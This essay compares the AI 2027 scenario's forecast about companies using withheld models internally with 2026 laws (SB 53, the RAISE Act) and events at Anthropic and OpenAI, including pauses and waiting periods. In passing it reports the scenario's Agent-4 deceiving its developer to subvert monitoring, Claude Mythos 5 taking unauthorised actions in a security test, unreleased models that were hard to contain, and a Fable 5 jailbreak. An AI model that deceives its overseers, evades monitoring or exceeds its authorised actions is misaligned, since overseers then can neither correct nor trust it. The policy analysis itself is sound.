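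The risk of misuse is mainly an objection to giving people access to the model. Ten thousand vetted users are easier to watch than the general public, and a company could limit how much each of them used the model. But some alignment research requires versions that don't refuse dangerous requests, and a monitor may struggle to tell a legitimate experiment from an attempt to build a weapon. Theft is a different problem, because access through a company's servers doesn't give users the weights. Announcing a capability could still make the weights a more attractive target, especially for thieves less well informed than China's spies.

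The later *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* accepts much larger leaks. It is a supplement to AI 2040, a follow-up scenario whose Plan A has the United States and China agree to limit AI development. The supplement recommends publishing nearly all AI research, including code and algorithms, while keeping the weights inside secure data centres. Each research centre could send out only about one megabyte of data a second. At that speed, sending out Agent-3's weights, which are about ten terabytes, would take nearly four months, even if the connection were used for nothing else.

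The plan very roughly estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects. The figure would be 47 per cent if auditors released only redacted reports, and 14 per cent if researchers could not leave the site or send anything out. The planners accept 67 per cent because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and they rely on the international agreement to limit how many new algorithms there are to leak. OpenBrain is racing without such an agreement, so the plan doesn't show that the company could safely publish its algorithms, though the company could still publish its scores.

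The planners also concede that full transparency might discourage companies from safety research that could make them look bad. Kokotajlo's published safety cases would have the same problem, because a company that had to publish every worrying result might look for fewer of them.

### What counts as deployment

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. But the promise covers only external deployment, so OpenBrain can use Agent-2 and Agent-3 internally for months without showing them to the institute. The European Union is also uninformed because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there.

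American state laws close only part of this loophole. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, which also leaves out internal use. A large developer must publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a new model, but not when it only uses the model internally.

Other parts of SB 53 do cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Only officials with a specific need to know may see them, and the public can't obtain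 them through a records request.

New York has nearly the same rules. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same definition of deployment and requires similar summaries, which go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Any change of schedule needs that office's approval, and the office may pass the summaries to other agencies. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same month in which OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

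If these laws applied to OpenBrain, the federal executive would no longer be the only part of government with official information about its internal models. State officials would receive a summary of any risk assessment of Agent-2 within months. Agent-4's sabotage might count as a critical safety incident, since under both laws that category includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenBrain would then have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York.

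But the public would still not learn what the models could do. Both laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A company that had automated its research and sincerely judged the system safe could report a low risk without saying how fast it was advancing. The EU AI Act requires companies to disclose information directly to regulators, whereas California requires public disclosures, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

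SB 53 also protects employees who tell the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger. OpenBrain's whistleblower goes to a newspaper, which is not on the list. If Kokotajlo is right about why a company would brief the President, federal authorities might be unsympathetic, and the state's Attorney General would be the safer choice.

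Proposals as well as laws often tie disclosure to release. A transparency proposal from Anthropic would require a company to publish documentation when it deployed a new model or added a substantial new capability to an existing one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A duty placed on the company need not depend on a release. SB 53 already requires developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally". If lawmakers also required the public report for such use, a company could still withhold a model like Agent-2, but it would have to disclose the risks it had found.

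## How far companies have acted as the scenario predicted

AI 2027's forecast about internal use combines four claims, any of which could prove true without the others:

1. AI companies use their strongest models themselves before the public can.
2. They use those models to speed up AI research.
3. They give danger as their reason for withholding them.
4. Outsiders don't know what the models can do.

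The dates for the more alarming parts of the forecast have not arrived yet. In the scenario, OpenBrain still releases its models within months during 2026, and the first model it withholds for long is Agent-2, in January 2027. Events up to December 2026 can therefore show whether companies have started to behave like OpenBrain, but not whether a company would keep its best model to itself for most of a year while its research sped up tenfold.

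Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of their own scenario doesn't settle the matter either, because the 65 per cent they gave its first year measures how fast AI improved, not who could use it. They also graded the scenario on how much AI speeds up research, and it scored low. The AI Futures Project explained that AI 2027 had set its estimate for early 2025 too high, because METR had not yet published a study that found AI slowing programmers down. By late 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the speed-up had reached roughly the level they had once assumed for the start of the year. They consider the low grade arguably too harsh, since the speed-up grew during 2025, but from a lower base.

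### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, but gave the model only to selected partners. Anthropic considered it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In the scenario, OpenBrain gives much the same reason for withholding Agent-2, but nine months later.

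Anthropic's staff were already working with the model. In the system card, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated AI made them about four times as productive. The figure came from an informal Slack poll with 130 responses, and the company warned that quick answers to this kind of question are unreliable. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, because experiments also need computing power.

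Anthropic also said that the advances it could identify behind Mythos Preview came from human researchers, without significant help from earlier models. If so, the company was using its best model for research by April, but its earlier models had not yet done much to help build Mythos Preview. In the scenario, by contrast, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help produce Agent-3.

Other figures confirm that internal use had become routine. Claude wrote or co-wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by May 2026, up from under 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding agent, according to The Batch's *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. OpenAI's president gave a similar share for his company. These figures are better evidence that staff use the models than that research is faster, since a company can write far more code without making many more discoveries.

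On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similar in capability to Mythos Preview. The public had therefore been able to read a detailed account of Mythos Preview for nine weeks before they could use a comparable model. The full delay also includes however long staff had been using Mythos Preview before its announcement in April. Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months was about the delay before a company announces a capability, not the delay before it releases one.

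The release also gave the public only restricted access to Anthropic's best model. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to selected partners, but with filters that block some requests. According to The Batch, the filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building cutting-edge AI. A customer who asks for help with these gets either a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public could therefore use the best model for most work but not for advanced AI research, the use that matters most in AI 2027.

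At first Anthropic hid one of these limits from customers, who got deliberately weakened answers from Fable 5 when they asked for help building advanced AI. Dean Ball, who has written about transparency with Kokotajlo, called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon made the restriction visible. The Batch still objected that Anthropic was stopping customers from building products that might compete with its own. The restriction could reflect that commercial motive, but it could also reflect concern about runaway AI research.

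The timing of Fable 5's release makes Anthropic look more sincere than OpenBrain. In the scenario, OpenBrain releases a model when its rivals catch up, whatever the evaluators have found. The Next Web reported that Fable 5 topped every major benchmark on release, so Anthropic was not responding to a better public model. It released Fable 5 once it had filters for the uses it considered dangerous. But Anthropic had also filed confidentially on 1 June to go public, which gave it a commercial reason to show off a strong product.

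Within days, the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5, and the model went offline on 12 June. A week later it was still unavailable. Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, wrote in *AI #173* that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix a jailbreak before the model returned. He thought this impossible, because a model that is good at writing secure code is also good at finding flaws in code. In AI 2027, officials tighten security around OpenBrain's internal models, but they don't take a released model away from the public. By restricting Fable 5, the government widened the gap between the models available to Anthropic's staff and those available to everyone else.

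### Models that staff are afraid to release

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies reportedly had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

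These fears differ from Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview. Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the danger that customers will misuse it, but the company's own staff are still exposed if the model itself deceives people and resists control.

Mills's report relies on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, not on published test results. That is a lot of sources for a claim about what employees believe, but much weaker support for the claim that the models can't be controlled, which depends on tests that outsiders can't examine. Worried employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

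Some of the models' abilities are publicly known, though. As Mills notes, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind some of the industry's most serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility includes how it uses models itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same point against OpenBrain, which doesn't sell Agent-2 because of the danger but keeps using it internally.

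Some people favour an arrangement that would be even closer to the scenario, in which the leading companies would keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders products built with them for business, science or mathematics. In AI 2027's race ending, people outside the inner circle get similar products from Agent-5.

### Limits on internal use

OpenBrain never slows its own research before the vote in October 2027, but real companies have briefly slowed theirs several times. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, as Nolan (2026) described in *Fortune*. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August.

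Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they had to meet defined security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases and pausing some training, "but neither is stopping".

Anthropic's CEO announced further measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies needed to slow AI development enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, but that stopping it was neither feasible nor desirable. Three of his measures affect the gap between internal and public models in different ways.

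Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause itself widens the gap between internal and public access, because staff can keep using models that the public is still waiting for.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model,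 according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

The remaining measure limits internal use directly. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The promise is an experiment and does not cover other internal uses. It also confirms part of the forecast, since Anthropic would not need to promise a wait unless it expected its researchers to start using a new model sooner. In AI 2027, Agent-3 follows Agent-2 by about two months, so a 14-day wait would take up roughly a quarter of that time.

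Lifland (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

Waiting periods have a greater effect because each new model has to go through one. Amodei wants the law to require waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how much such a requirement would delay superintelligence.

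| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

These estimates assume that the company observes the waiting period for every new model throughout the speed-up. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of figures are not independent. They explain that a waiting period causes little delay because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

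Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique, but he would make the wait longer. The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. The mathematician Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the new essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

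Other critics doubt that the pretraining delay sets Anthropic back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Lifland's estimate of two to three days is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the measures to hurt the company much.

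The staff transfers are harder to dismiss. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to safety and security work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

### Several leaders, and a partly informed public

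In AI 2027, one company leads, and its rivals' releases push it to release models of its own. In 2026 at least two companies were near the front, which by the scenario's logic should have brought the best models out sooner. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back in the autumn. The scenario doesn't cover the case where the leaders hold back together, so that neither pressures the other to release.

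Chinese companies could still put pressure on American companies to release their models. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept releasing their models, the public would probably have models comparable to today's withheld ones within about a year, though American companies would be using better ones by then.

Outsiders also know more than they do in the scenario. Selected partners have used Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and a British government institute has tested Mythos 5. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. In AI 2027, the British institute does not see Agent-2 or Agent-3 before August 2027. This comparison is slightly too favorable to Anthropic, because Mythos 5 was already in restricted release and OpenBrain's models were not.

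None of this refutes the prediction in Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project essay that companies would try to hide AGI. According to Mills, internal models had not yet far surpassed people in almost every field. Companies may be open about models that fall short of AGI and become secretive later, when they have more to fear from rivals and regulators.

Outsiders also know more about some uses of these models than others. Mathematicians can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without access to the model that helped produce it, but outsiders have no similar way to check how much a model speeds up its own company's research. Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence on that question.
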